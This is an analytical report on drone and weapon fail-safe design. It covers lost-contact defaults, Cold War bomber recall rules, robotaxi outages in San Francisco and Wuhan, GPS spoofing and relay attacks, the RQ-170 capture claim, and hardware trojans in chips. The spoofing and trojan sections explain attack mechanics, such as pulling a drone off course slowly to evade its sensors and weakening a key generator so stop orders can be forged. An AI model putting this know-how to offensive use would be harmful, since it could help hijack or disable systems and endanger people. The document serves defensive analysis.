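Engineers call a system fail-safe if it goes to a harmless state when something breaks. On an old railway signal, for example, the arm moves to "danger" if the cable controlling it snaps. But the harmless state isn't always a stop. US Coast Guard regulations define a fail-safe system as one that returns to a predetermined state "of least critical consequence". A burner valve should close, but the control for a ship's speed should stay as it is, presumably because a ship that suddenly loses power may drift into something.

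A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure. Automatic landing is the classic example, because an aircraft just above the runway can't stop and wait for help. If something fails below a set height, the aircraft can still complete the approach and landing automatically, according to Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition*. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires the chance of losing the whole system below that height to be "extremely remote". Manufacturers must also take special precautions against backup systems disengaging at the same time.

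Neither approach fits a weapon well. *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems*, the US federal regulation on automatic train control, defines a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury or damage to equipment when the system fails. A drone over a battlefield may have no such state. The enemy may capture it if it lands or shoot it down if it circles, and if it carries on, it may kill people its commander wanted to spare. An enemy can also choose when contact fails and cut off many drones at once, whereas ordinary faults come at random.

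The drone also needs a way to detect that it has lost contact. If the control station transmits only when it has an order to give, the drone can't distinguish a quiet channel from a blocked one. The station can send routine messages, so that the drone detects a loss of contact when several in a row fail to arrive. If the designers set too short a limit on how long the drone waits for these messages, flying behind a hill will trigger the default, but a longer limit gives a jammer more time to block a genuine order before the default takes effect.

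### How positive control worked

In the late 1950s the US Air Force feared that a Soviet attack would destroy its bombers on the ground. It wanted to launch them on an uncertain warning without starting a war if the warning proved false. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) reports that President Eisenhower approved a solution called "positive control" in 1958. Crews would take off and fly to a set point outside Soviet territory, but would attack only if they received a further order.

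The sources disagree about what crews did at that point. The Office of the Historian's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* says they turned for home unless they had received the "go" word. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* gives the same account. Burr writes that they circled until they were ordered to attack or return. Perhaps crews circled for a limited time and then went home, which is how Daniel Ellsberg describes the rule at one base. The difference matters under jamming, because a crew waiting for permission to return could run short of fuel.

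The Air Force chief of staff told the other service chiefs that the go word had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft in tests, and that he expected to get close to 100 per cent. He promised that the method would put bombers in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alarm was false. That promise covered only the risk of an accidental attack. In a real war, at a 95 per cent success rate, five bombers in every hundred would have turned back by mistake, even without enemy interference.

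His memo doesn't mention jamming, but under the rule the Soviets could have sent bombers home as effectively by blocking the go order as by forging a recall. According to Time, crews that received the order also had to check it with base command. The check protected them against a forged go order but gave a jammer a second exchange to block.

Stopping the whole force this way would have been difficult, since the bombers flew different routes and commanders could repeat the order. Commanders also kept in touch with crews during Head Start, an exercise that kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock from September to December 1958. Headquarters sent the crews frequent messages that needed no answer, and a different type of message would have committed them to combat, according to the National Security Archive. A crew that stopped hearing the routine messages could at least suspect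 that something was wrong.

Once a crew had accepted the go order, the default reversed and silence meant carry on. Ellsberg explained that there was no authenticated order to stop. Missiles never had the earlier, cautious stage. Burr recounts that in 1960 the National Security Council's planning board questioned whether the United States should launch "irrecallable" missiles solely on the basis of a warning system.

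Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the Navy, by contrast, resisted locks on its submarines' weapons because it feared the submarines would be unable to communicate. If a lock opens only with a code sent from shore, a crew that can't receive the code can't fire, and an enemy could cause this by blocking the signal.

### Would the pilots have turned back?

Ellsberg asked the commander of a small American air base at Kunsan, South Korea, what his pilots would do if they received no go order. The commander, a major, had ten single-seat aircraft, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb. His orders barred him from launching them under positive control because the base was so close to enemy territory, but he said he would launch them anyway if he thought they were in danger. They would fly to a meeting point and circle, often losing radio contact with him within minutes.

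The major thought the pilots would come back if the alarm was false and no order came, then added, "Most of them." He said that if one pilot went on to a target, they "might as well all go".

This is one officer's guess, which Ellsberg retold more than half a century later, and it doesn't show what the pilots would have done. But the worry was reasonable. A pilot who heard nothing from Kunsan couldn't tell whether the alarm had been false or a Soviet bomb had destroyed the base. The rule told him to go home in both cases, but he might have taken the silence as proof that the war had begun. A drone would follow the rule, so it wouldn't start a war on a guess, but it would also go home if the base had been destroyed.

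### When is silence a reason to stop?

A simple rule can compare the two mistakes. Let H be the cost of a needless halt, R the cost of running on against a genuine stop order, and q the probability that the silence hides such an order. If the drone stops, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)H. If it carries on, the expected cost is qR. Stopping is cheaper when

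qR > (1 − q)H, which means q > H ÷ (H + R).

Suppose a drone is protecting infantry as they retreat, and a needless halt would do nine times as much harm as running on. H:R is 9:1, so the drone should stop only if q is above 90 per cent. For a drone attacking a truck in a crowded town, the ratio might be 1:9, and it should stop if q is above 10 per cent. If q is 30 per cent, the first drone should carry on and the second should stop.

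Putting numbers on H and R means weighing civilian deaths against a lost battle, which engineers can't settle by calculation. q is also hard to estimate because the enemy can change it. Suppose an air force flies 1,000 missions of the second kind, with H = 1 and R = 9, and its commanders send a stop order on 50 of them. The table shows three invented situations.

| What causes the silence | Silent missions with a stop order | Silent missions without one | q | Total cost if silent drones stop | Total cost if they carry on |
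|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults on 5% of all missions | 2.5 | 47.5 | 5% | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| Enemy blocks 90% of stop orders, and faults affect 5% of the other missions | 45 | 47.5 | 49% | 47.5 | 405 |
| Enemy jams 90% of all missions | 45 | 855 | 5% | 855 | 405 |

In the first row, q is 5 per cent, below the 10 per cent threshold, so the drones should carry on. If an enemy learns this and starts blocking stop orders, q rises to 49 per cent and the drones should stop. But once the designers make that change, the enemy can jam nearly everything and halt 855 missions that commanders wanted to continue. q then falls back to 5 per cent, which makes stopping the wrong default.

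Designers who can't predict the enemy's choice can compare the worst result of each option. Stopping could lead to a loss of 855, and carrying on to a loss of 405. Carrying on is better here, even though a missed stop is nine times as bad as a needless halt, because commanders send a stop order on only 5 per cent of missions. If they sent one on more than 10 per cent, stopping would have the better worst case.

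Designers can base a unit's default response to lost contact on how often commanders send stop orders, since an enemy can't change that rate by jamming. But a stop order is far more likely than usual on the day a ceasefire is due, so technicians should load a different default before take-off.

Blocking only the stop orders also requires an enemy who wants the attack to continue and can tell when a stop order goes out. The station can make stop orders harder to detect by sending routine messages that look the same to an eavesdropper.

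### Defaults between stopping and carrying on

Designers can also choose something between a full stop and a full attack, such as having the unit hold fire but keep moving. An enemy could then prevent it from firing by briefly jamming its communications whenever it was about to shoot. Worse, a ground vehicle might keep driving towards guns it was no longer allowed to fire at.

If a unit that loses contact may finish a task its commander has already approved, jamming will stop the commander from withdrawing approval, though it won't save the target. Suppose a drone has permission to destroy a parked truck. The enemy could load prisoners into the truck and then jam the link, so that the commander sees them too late or can't call off the attack. The enemy could also trick the commander into approving an attack on a decoy, then jam the link before the commander can correct the mistake. Broad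 tasks increase the risk, because "destroy the trucks on this road" leaves a drone out of the commander's control for much longer than "destroy this truck".

With authority that expires, the drone may attack only for a limited time unless its commander renews the permission. Suppose each permission lasts 30 minutes and the station renews it every five. An enemy who wants to stop the drone must jam it for 25 to 30 minutes, which gives the drone's operators time to find the jammer. Jamming can also block a stop order for the same 25 to 30 minutes, which helps an enemy who wants the attack to continue. Shorter permissions reduce the time a stop order can be blocked but make the drone easier to disable.

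Expiring authority also gives an enemy a reason to tamper with the drone's clock. If the station renews a whole squadron's authority at the same moment, one long period of jamming will disarm all the drones at once. If the drones fly home instead, false navigation signals can lead them to the wrong place.

### Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. An unsure car may ask a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer.

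This worked for several hours, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed, according to a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026). Some of the waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transport authority, says people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. In its summary it also refers to more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

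The number of stops overstates the problem in one way, because Waymo included some caused by ordinary traffic. Waymo also reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But even a small share of failures interfered with emergency services. One stalled taxi helped delay an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because cancelling new trips didn't clear the cars already in the road.

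Waymo blames a shortage of human attention, not a loss of radio contact. The company has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, and all 70 assistants had worked only on this outage and taken 30 seconds per request, the last car would have waited about six minutes. In a military force whose drones ask a person before they act, an enemy could cause the same kind of delay without jamming anything, by creating enough confusing situations to make many drones ask at once.

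Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out. According to a company manager in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Waymo can now send this information to the fleet, so cars at dark junctions don't need to request help. This moves the default towards carrying on, but it also lets one message make many cars less cautious, so Waymo has to protect that message from forgery as carefully as a stop order.

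### The Wuhan stoppage

A stoppage in China may be closer to what jamming would do. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go began stopping on roads across Wuhan, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer cited by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. Caixin Global puts the local fleet at more than 1,000. There were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries.

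Police blamed a suspected system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost communication with Baidu's central system, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). A recorded message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause, which fits his explanation. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a communication fault or a software weakness had triggered a "safe stop". Baidu had not commented on the cause four weeks later, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), so it remains unproven that lost contact stopped the cars.

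If Zhu is right, a single fault made at least 100 cars stop without anyone sending them a false order. Military designers should take that seriously, though a drone force may have better backup links than a taxi company. Zhu also argued that the cars should have pulled over instead of stopping in traffic. One passenger was stuck on an elevated ring road, and his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because cars were passing so close.

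## Can false navigation signals make drones land or turn back?

False navigation signals can make civilian drones descend, hover or fly the wrong way, as researchers have shown in outdoor tests. Nobody has publicly proved that such signals brought a military drone down intact, although Iran claims to have brought one down this way in 2011. The danger is greatest for drones that fly home or land when they lose contact, because they need to know their position to do either, and most get it from satellites. An enemy who can falsify that position can cause a false stop without forging an order.

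### How a receiver finds its position

A navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light, about 300 metres per microsecond, to get its distance from the satellite. Because the receiver's clock is cheap and slightly wrong, the receiver also has to work out the clock's error.

Suppose a drone is on a straight line between two transmitters, A and B, which are 30 kilometres apart. A signal takes 100 microseconds to travel between them. If A's signal took 40 microseconds to reach the drone and B's took 60, the drone is 12 kilometres from A. If the drone's clock is 5 microseconds fast, it measures 45 and 65 instead. These add up to 110, which is 10 too many, so each measurement must be 5 microseconds too long. Two transmitters are therefore enough to find one coordinate and the clock error.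 A real receiver has to find three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs four satellites.

Suppose an enemy imitates both transmitters, so that each signal seems to take 50 microseconds. The drone calculates that it is 15 kilometres from A, an error of 3 kilometres. The times still add up to 100 microseconds, so nothing looks wrong.

Receivers usually pick up more satellites than they need and can use the spare ones to look for a signal that is inconsistent with the rest. This check catches a faulty satellite but not a careful forger, whose signals are all consistent with one another.

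GPS, the American system, has an encrypted military signal and an open civil one. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2012 that civil GPS signals are like Monopoly money, because they have a detailed design but no protection against counterfeiting. The real signals are also extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a forger needs little power to drown them out.

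### How a wrong position leads to a landing

Many drones are programmed not to fly in certain areas, such as around airports, and some land if they detect that they are inside one. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 two researchers, Huang and Yang, forced a DJI drone to land by giving it a false position inside a no-fly zone. If an army programmed its drones to stay away from hospitals, an enemy could try to exploit that rule in a similar way.

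A drone flying home steers towards stored coordinates. If home is 40 kilometres to the west, false signals could shift the drone's calculated position 30 kilometres west of its true position. The drone would then fly 10 kilometres, calculate that it had arrived, and land 30 kilometres short of its base. The enemy has to keep the false signals going and the shift steady for the whole flight. They also need suitable ground where the drone comes down.

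False signals can also make a hovering drone calculate that it is drifting upwards, so it descends to correct the error. The University of Texas team used this effect in 2012.

### The Texas tests

The team's target was a Hornet Mini, a small unmanned helicopter of a type that police forces used. It cost about $80,000. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a rehearsal on the university's campus and a test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. In the test, the transmitter stood on a hilltop 620 metres from the helicopter, which hovered 15 to 18 metres above the desert.

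False GPS signals indicated that the helicopter was rising, and it dived. A safety pilot took over when it was about 3 metres above the ground. The helicopter's software took its height from an altimeter rather than GPS, but it used vertical speed from GPS to update its height estimate. The altimeter didn't protect the helicopter because the software combined the two measurements instead of using one to check the other.

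The helicopter was in its standard configuration, with a u-blox civil receiver, and the team says its transmitter had also captured every other civil receiver it had tried, across many models. These results are good evidence that civil drones of the time were vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that an enemy could steer one to a chosen place. Shepard and colleagues claimed only short-term control, explaining that making a drone crash is fairly easy, while steering it precisely requires knowing its true position to within metres at every moment. An enemy would probably need radar or a similar tracking system to do that.

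*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's control of the aircraft as "rudimentary" and reports that the navigation errors caused it to crash. Humphreys had told Congress that the safety pilot prevented a crash. Perhaps the paper describes what would have happened without the pilot.

Humphreys also said that an attacker could do this "from miles away". In his written testimony he estimated a range of several tens of kilometres, but the test covered only 0.62 kilometres. The radio signal could plausibly reach that far because it needs so little power, but tracking a moving drone accurately at that distance would be much harder.

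The transmitter's parts cost between $1,000 and $2,000. Humphreys thought that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build one from scratch with a year's work, and that a capable state could easily do so. An attacker who only wanted to confuse a drone could use ordinary test equipment.

### How four consumer drones reacted

Noh and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, wanted to remove hostile drones from places such as airports. They assumed the defenders would already be jamming the pilot's radio, leaving the drone to fly a stored route by GPS. They studied what four drone models did when a false GPS signal interrupted the real one.

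| Drone | First reaction | After the false signal took over | Largest steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovered without GPS | Hovered using the false position | About 19° |
| DJI Phantom 4 | Hovered using optical sensors | Hovered using the false position | Less than 3° |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovered | Resumed its route after about a minute, using the false position | 10° |
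| 3DR Solo | Held its height with a barometer | Ignored GPS until a pilot intervened | Less than 9°, in simulation only |

The last column shows how far each drone's path differed from the direction the researchers intended. They flew each of the first three models ten times. In the Bebop tests, the drone was heading for the penalty spot of a small football pitch, and the false signal gave its position as 20 metres south of that spot. The drone moved north every time.

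The Phantom 4 also used GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, and did not accept the false GPS position until the researchers interfered with GLONASS as well. Using a second system made the attack harder, but an enemy can jam both. The Phantom 4 was easier to steer accurately with false signals than the Phantom 3. The researchers suggest that this was because its cameras and ultrasonic sensors made it fly more steadily.

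The Solo coped best with a crude false signal. Its software compared the speed from GPS with the speed from its motion sensors ten times a second, and switched to a mode that didn't use GPS if the two speeds didn't match for about a second. It stayed in that mode until a pilot gave a new command. The researchers could steer it only with a subtler attack, which they tested in a simulator using the drone's real flight software.

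Noh and colleagues considered hovering a failure, because a drone might be carrying explosives and they wanted to move it away. But an enemy who wants to halt an attack may be satisfied with making the drones hover. By that standard, the crude signal worked against all four models, although the Bebop resumed its route after about a minute. With its radio jammed, the Solo would have held its altitude until a pilot regained contact or the battery ran low.

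A designer could make the software slower to react, but it would follow a false position for longer. Making it quicker would cause needless halts among tall buildings, which block and reflect satellite signals. The researchers expected even terrorists to choose a slower setting, because they would want their drones to finish the mission.

### Did Iran capture the RQ-170 this way?

The United States lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth spy drone, on 29 November 2011, and Iran soon displayed it on television. The drone was largely intact, though one wing was dented and banners hid its underside.

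The fullest account comes from an unnamed Iranian engineer quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, who said he was working on the captured aircraft. He said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's link to its pilots, which put it on autopilot, then fed it false GPS coordinates so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. He said the altitudes of the landing site and the base differed by a few metres, which explained the damage to the drone's underside. He offered no data that outsiders could check.

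The first step of the engineer's account fits the aircraft's design. Dawn reported that the Sentinel was programmed to fly back to base if it lost its data link. Jamming would therefore have made it depend on its own navigation, as he said.

American officials denied that Iran was responsible. A Pentagon spokesman saw no sign of "hostile activity of any kind", according to Good Morning America. General Schwartz of the US Air Force also rejected Iran's claim and said investigators had considered a combination of pilot error and technical faults, SecurityWeek reported. A congressional official told Fox News that the CIA's review had found an American technical problem, but a former intelligence official said the reviewers couldn't reproduce it.

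The American account also has weaknesses. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan first said the drone had been flying over western Afghanistan, but it came down about 225 kilometres inside Iran. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reports that officials thought a navigation failure was the probable cause, and comments that it wasn't clear how they would know whether someone had hacked the drone. A successful spoofing attack could look like a navigation failure to a pilot who had already lost contact.

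Specialists disagreed about how plausible Iran's story was:

- Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told The Christian Science Monitor that it was "certainly possible" to redirect a drone this way, though not easy.
- Kevin Gambold, of a British drone company, told the Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets* that he would be amazed if the Iranians even knew how.
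- WIRED magazine, in an extract on the website of the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory (2011), called the claim "not implausible" in substance but far harder to carry out than Iran suggested.
- Some GPS experts thought the technique technically possible but would not bet on it, according to Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*.

Shepard and colleagues called Iran's claims highly questionable, because the drone should have been using the encrypted military signal. But they repeated a suggestion that Iran could have jammed the military signal and forged the civil one, if the drone was programmed to switch to civil GPS when it lost the military signal. Nobody outside the programme knows whether it was programmed this way.

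Even then, Iran would have had to track a stealth aircraft closely enough to guide it down to suitable ground. Jamming followed by a navigation failure, or a malfunction that Iran didn't cause, depends on fewer conditions. The best evidence for Iran's account is that the aircraft was in one piece, which American officials hadn't explained. A guided landing is possible, but on the public evidence it is the least likely of these explanations.

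Officials had also hoped that the drone would destroy itself, according to Government Executive. False signals could defeat a self-destruct system that relies on the aircraft's position, because the system would not trigger if the aircraft appeared to be over its own base.

### Meacons and the limits of encryption

An enemy who can't forge a signal may still be able to re-broadcast a genuine one. Britain did this in the Second World War with stations called meacons (short for "masking beacons"). German bomber crews navigated by taking bearings on radio beacons. The meacons re-broadcast the beacons' signals on the same frequencies, so crews who tuned in to the copy got a false bearing. Some landed in England, but darkness, bad weather and fuel shortages also led crews astray, so it is hard to say how many of these landings the meacons alone caused.

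The same principle works against satellite navigation, even when the signals are encrypted, because the enemy doesn't have to decode them. In the earlier example, suppose the enemy puts an antenna 15 kilometres from A and re-broadcasts what it receives. Both signals take 50 microseconds to reach the antenna, and the relay adds 5 to each. The drone measures 55 microseconds for both and calculates that its clock is 5 microseconds fast and that it is 15 kilometres from A, where the enemy's antenna is.

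This simple relay gives every drone in range the same false position. That would be enough to trigger a drone's no-fly-zone restrictions or disrupt its route, but it would work poorly for guiding a drone to a particular landing place.

### Diverted drones in 2025 and 2026

Russia and Ukraine both send attack drones hundreds of kilometres into enemy territory and use false navigation signals to defend against them. Official figures can't show how often these signals work. Ukraine's air force, for example, has often given one total for drones that it "shot down or suppressed". The suppressed ones may include drones that jammers sent off course, drones that followed a false position and decoys that ran out of fuel. An air force also has a reason to count a missing drone as a success.

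A wreck in a neighbouring country is ambiguous too. When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland one night in September 2025, Belarus said that electronic warfare had pushed some of them off course, while the Polish government said that Russia had sent them deliberately. The number of drones doesn't show which account is right, since identical receivers would all follow the same false signal, another case of correlated failure. The drones' flight records would be better evidence. If the satellite position had moved away from the position implied by the motion sensors, somebody had probably spoofed the drones. If the two had agreed all the way to Poland, the drones were probably following their programmed routes.

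### Which defences prevent a false landing?

The encrypted military GPS signal prevents an enemy from forging a position of its choice, and it is the strongest single protection against a false landing. It doesn't prevent jamming, and it loses most of its value if the drone switches to the civil signal whenever the military one disappears. Designers can let a drone keep flying on civil GPS but forbid it to land based on civil GPS alone.

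OSNMA, the authentication service of Europe's Galileo satellites, lets a receiver reject made-up navigation data. It doesn't authenticate the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite, so a re-broadcast copy can still pass. The receiver also has to wait, usually for 30 seconds, for the key it needs to detect false data. A drone flying at 120 kilometres per hour covers a kilometre in that time. The civil GPS schemes under discussion in 2012 left five minutes between checks, or 10 kilometres at that speed. Shepard and colleagues preferred to put the secret into the ranging code itself, which is harder to imitate.

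A drone with an array of several antennas can detect false signals by the direction they come from. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while one enemy transmitter sends all its false signals from the same place. The drone can then reduce its sensitivity in that direction. This works against both invented and re-broadcast signals, though several transmitters in different places make it harder. Noh and colleagues considered consumer drones too small to carry enough antennas far enough apart, but long-range attack drones have more room, and Russia fits arrays to many of its own.

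Motion sensors, also called inertial sensors, measure acceleration and turning, so a radio signal can't deceive them directly. But their small errors accumulate. With a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, a drone's calculated position would be about 1.8 kilometres out after ten minutes (½ × 0.01 × 600²). Most drones therefore use satellites to correct the motion sensors, so an enemy who forges the satellite signals can gradually shift the calculated position. Humphreys estimated that a forger could add a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared to a small drone without its sensors revealing the attack, but perhaps only 0.1 to a larger aircraft with better sensors. After one minute, those would produce errors of 900 and 180 metres. Better sensors slow the enemy down only if the software checks whether they disagree with the satellite signals.

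A drone can find its position by comparing camera images of the ground with stored pictures. This needs no radio, and the error doesn't grow with time as a motion sensor's does. It works badly over the sea, fresh snow or thick cloud, and bombing can change the landscape. Humphreys called Google's driverless car a good model because it constantly checked GPS against its cameras, radar and laser sensors.

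| Defence | Does it prevent a false landing? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted military signal | Yes, if the signal is forged and the drone doesn't rely on civil GPS instead | Jamming leaves the drone to drift on its motion sensors |
| Galileo's authenticated data | Only if the enemy has to invent the data | A re-broadcast signal can move the drone's position |
| Antenna array | Usually, against one transmitter | Several transmitters, or very strong jamming |
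| Motion sensors as a check on satellites | Only if the false position changes too fast | The enemy can pull the drone away slowly |
| Motion sensors alone | Yes, if the drone isn't allowed to land on an uncertain position | The drone drifts further off course with time |
| Camera and stored pictures | Yes, where it recognises the ground | The drone drifts where it doesn't |

An attack drone's owner is usually better off if the drone drifts than if the enemy captures it, even though a drone that is 2 kilometres off course may miss its target. Drift can be worse for people on the ground, because an armed drone may still attack whatever is at the place it wrongly calculates to be its target.

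The safest rule for a returning drone is to land only after separate proof that it has reached its base, such as a camera match or an authenticated short-range signal from the base. An enemy could still jam that signal or block the camera's view of the ground with smoke. The drone would then have to circle until its fuel ran out, so its designers would have to decide where it should come down.

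## Can a disabling switch be hidden in chips, software or AI models?

An enemy can hide a disabling switch in a chip, a program or an AI model, and researchers have demonstrated switches that pass ordinary tests. Nobody has publicly proved that a state used one to halt an enemy's weapons in wartime. Using the switch may be harder than hiding it, because the enemy has to get the tampered part into the right weapon, often years ahead, and then trigger it at the right moment.

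### How a hardware trojan works

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip. It usually has a trigger, which responds to a rare event, and a payload, which is the effect it sets off. The trigger keeps the payload hidden while the owner tests the chip. If the trigger responds only to one particular 64-bit number, for example, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

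Disabling a system can be much simpler than controlling it remotely. An enemy who wants to steer a drone has to send a stream of commands that its software understands, but disabling the drone only requires breaking one thing it can't fly without, such as the signal that drives its motors.

A trojan in the circuit that checks signed stop orders could also cause a missed stop, by making the circuit reject every order, including those from the drone's own commander. A trojan that made the circuit accept every order would cause the drone to obey a stop order from anyone.

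The trigger has to reach the chip, which is easiest when the weapon has a radio. A receiver must process a message before rejecting it, so a trojan in the receiver could respond to a number inside a message that fails authentication. A trojan in a sealed missile with no radio is much harder to trigger. The enemy would have to use something the missile already senses, such as a radar echo, or set the trojan to act after a certain number of hours, without knowing whether there would be a war at that time. A trojan that responded to the shock of launch would also spoil the owner's test launches, and engineers would investigate.

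| Where the trojan enters | Who could insert it | Which chips it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An employee or an intruder in the design firm | Every chip of that design |
| Bought-in circuit blocks | The firm that sells the block | Every chip that includes the block |
| Fabrication | The factory, or someone who alters the design file on its way there | Every chip made from the altered design |
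| Assembly and shipping | Someone who swaps a chip for a doctored copy | The chips they handle |
| Repair | A technician or a supplier of spare parts | Usually a few |

### Changing a chip without changing its appearance

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to alter a chip without adding or moving any part of the circuit. Chipmakers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can fix a circuit's output at 1, whatever its input. The wires and the outlines of the transistors stay the same, so the change would be extremely difficult for inspectors to see.

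Their main example was the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The trojan fixes most of the bits in the generator's memory, so that its output depends on only a few unpredictable ones. With 32 unpredictable bits instead of 128, the output still passed NIST's tests for randomness. The chip's self-test, which runs a fixed input through the circuit and reduces the result to a checksum, didn't catch the change either. An attacker who knows the test can choose the fixed bits to give the right checksum.

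This trojan wouldn't halt anything by itself, but it could help an enemy forge a stop order. If a control station uses the chip to create a 128-bit secret key for its drones, the trojan leaves only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible keys. An enemy who has recorded one authenticated message and can test a million keys a second would try them all in 72 minutes, without physical access to a drone.

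Becker and colleagues thought an attacker would find it hardest to work out the chip's design and learn how its owner tests it. They noted that nobody had yet found a real hardware trojan and that all known examples came from universities.

### The A2 trojan

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (*A2*, 2016) manufactured a processor with a trojan in it. The trigger is a tiny capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a nearby wire switches on and off, the capacitor gains a little charge, which then slowly leaks away. In normal use the wire switches too rarely for the charge to build up. A program written for the purpose can switch the wire fast enough to push the capacitor's voltage past a threshold, and the trojan then changes one bit in the processor.

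Each step adds less voltage than the one before. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full voltage and leakage is negligible, the voltage after n steps is 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the full value. A trojan that acts at half of full voltage would therefore act at the seventh step (1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52). The manufactured triggers needed about 7 to 14 steps on average, depending on their design and how fast the wire switched.

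The trojan changed the bit that marks whether a program has full privileges, so it gave an attacker control of the machine instead of halting it. It worked in all ten chips the team tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100°C. Five ordinary programs run at the same temperatures didn't trigger it. The trojan took up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip's area.

A bit that stops the processor would probably be no harder to attack than the privilege bit. But Yang and colleagues triggered the trojan by running their own program on the chip, which an enemy can rarely do on a weapon. They also knew the design, because they had laid out the chip themselves. An attacker in a factory would first have to work out from the layout which wire to tap and which bit to change, which the team expected to be possible but more difficult.

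### Was there a backdoor in the ProASIC3?

The best-known claim of a backdoor in a real military chip concerns the ProASIC3, made by the American company Microsemi. Customers configure this chip themselves after buying it. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) announced that they had found a backdoor in the silicon itself and extracted the secret key that opened it. They said an attacker with this key could reprogram the chip or permanently damage it.

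Microsemi at first said it had "not been able to confirm or deny" the claims, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*. New Electronics' *microsemi reacts to proasic3 fpga backdoor claim* reported that the company also denied designing any feature that would let someone bypass the user's security. In a fuller reply, which appears in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), Microsemi said that it disabled the internal test mode in all the chips it shipped, and that only a customer's own passcode could open it. The researchers answered that they could extract the passcode too, and that four chip families had the same backdoor key.

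The weakness seems to have been real, but it was probably a test feature, not a deliberate disabling switch. Skorobogatov later wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had confirmed it was the factory test interface. He also denied ever saying that China had planted it, as many reports claimed. But his letter to governments, which asked for money to develop his scanning technique, had stressed that the chip was made in China.

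The letter also overstated the threat by suggesting that an attacker could use the backdoor against millions of systems, because the attacker needs access to the chip's test connection. Two engineers who commented on Schneier's blog disagreed about how easy it would be to get that access. One said that designers usually leave the connection unused in the field, while the other said he always wired it to a processor so that he could update the chip without opening the case. With that wiring, an intruder who reached the processor over a network might also reach the chip.

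### How often do inspectors miss a swapped part?

Designers assemble chips from a library of small standard circuits called cells, each doing a simple job such as reversing a signal. An attacker who gets hold of the design file could replace one cell with another of the same width. Inspectors look for such swaps by stripping a chip down from the back and photographing it with an electron microscope. The images show bright dots where vertical connections meet the cell, and different cells usually have different patterns of dots.

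In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared these patterns in chips from four generations. Their similarity score is the share of dots that match, so two cells with 12 matching dots out of 16 score 0.75. They then tested how often their method would miss a swap between cells in the ten most similar pairs.

| Chip generation (smaller is newer) | Average similarity | Pairs with identical patterns | Missed swaps in the ten most similar pairs |
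|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | Nearly all for one pair, almost none for the other nine |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | About 20% or less for eight pairs, about 50% for two |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | Nearly all for one pair, fewer for the others |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Very many for five pairs, far fewer for the other five |

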